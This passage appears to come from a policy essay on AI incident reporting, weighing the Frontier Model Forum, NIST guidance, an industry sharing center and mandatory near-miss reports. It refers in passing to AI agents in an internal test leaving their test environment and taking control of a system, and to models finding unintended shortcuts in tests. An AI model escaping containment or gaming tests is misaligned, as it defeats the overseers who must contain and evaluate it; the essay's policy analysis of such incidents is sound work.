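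The Frontier Model Forum already has an agreement, and its members could share a jailbreak within hours. But a warning through the Forum would have reached five other companies but not Hugging Face, which isn't a member.

A government clearinghouse could require reports from everyone, and Washington has started to build parts of one. According to Hoefer, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers in October to disclose incidents immediately and put a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process. NIST, NSA and CISA have issued voluntary guidance and invite reports of near misses as well as incidents. The guidance's three reporting practices cover the people affected, the government and the public, but none specifically covers warning rival developers. Parnes (2026) objects that the guidance leaves victims exposed, in *NIST published the script for rogue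 AI agents. What about the victims?* In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed sharing incident information as future work.

Reports about a developer's own software are reasonably safe to send to a government, but reports about users are riskier because one of the recipients is the National Security Agency, an intelligence service. A clearinghouse that only forwarded tips about users would also leave courts no official decision to review, which is already a problem with police referrals to platforms.

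*AI Security Priorities* favors a dedicated information sharing and analysis center, like the one banks have used since 1999, and suggests options such as membership fees and different levels of access. Such a center could admit Hugging Face and small developers as well as large ones, but it might resemble an industry body if the leading developers paid most of its costs. A nonprofit could have an appeals panel with a biologist on it, but it couldn't make a company restore the virologist's account unless members had agreed in advance to follow its decisions.

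Several organizations could divide the work. The Forum could keep handling jailbreaks, with wider membership. A neutral nonprofit could collect reports of near misses, following the aviation model, and a government office could receive reports of serious incidents, with the power to investigate them. Warnings about people need stricter rules whichever organization handles them, and suspicions about someone's questions shouldn't be shared through an exchange at all.

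### How much should companies have to report?

Most proposals ask for more reporting than companies want, but some would not have covered the July case. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) compares frontier AI with aviation and nuclear power and calls for a legal mandate to report incidents, but only after a company has deployed a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a system that is open to users as well as developers and is also for incidents after deployment. The agents in July were in an internal test, and OpenAI had never planned to release the model behind most of the attack.

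The European Union already requires reports of serious incidents, but only those that involve actual harm, such as a death or serious damage to property, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. Nothing before July 11 would have met that standard. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) would extend the EU's rule to all types of incidents, with deadlines from 24 hours for the worst to 15 days for the mildest. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) draws on other industries to argue for a mixed system, and Dixon and Frase later supported mandatory reports of near misses.

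The main objection is that there would be too many reports, which is why the Frontier Model Forum wants narrow definitions and would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing. It adds that short deadlines would produce unreliable reports if companies were expected to have found the cause by then. The worry about volume is reasonable, because models often find unintended shortcuts in tests and an agency would learn very little from a report on each one.

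But voluntary sharing was available in May and June. The Forum's agreement includes "model autonomy" among its capabilities of concern, yet in its account of the weeks before the break-in, OpenAI mentions only one warning to another company, the report to JFrog. A narrower duty to report would answer much of the objection about volume. Companies would have to report a near miss only when an agent had left its test environment or taken control of a system, and they could send a two-line notice first and the analysis later. The events of May 26 and June 26 would have qualified.

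Prompt reports prevent harm only if someone acts on them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) identifies a gap between reporting and mitigation, and calls for clearer links between incident reports and specific safety measures. On June 27, OpenAI received a correct report from its own monitoring system, investigated it, and let the test continue. An outside body would have needed the authority to ask for a pause, or at least someone willing to follow up the next morning.
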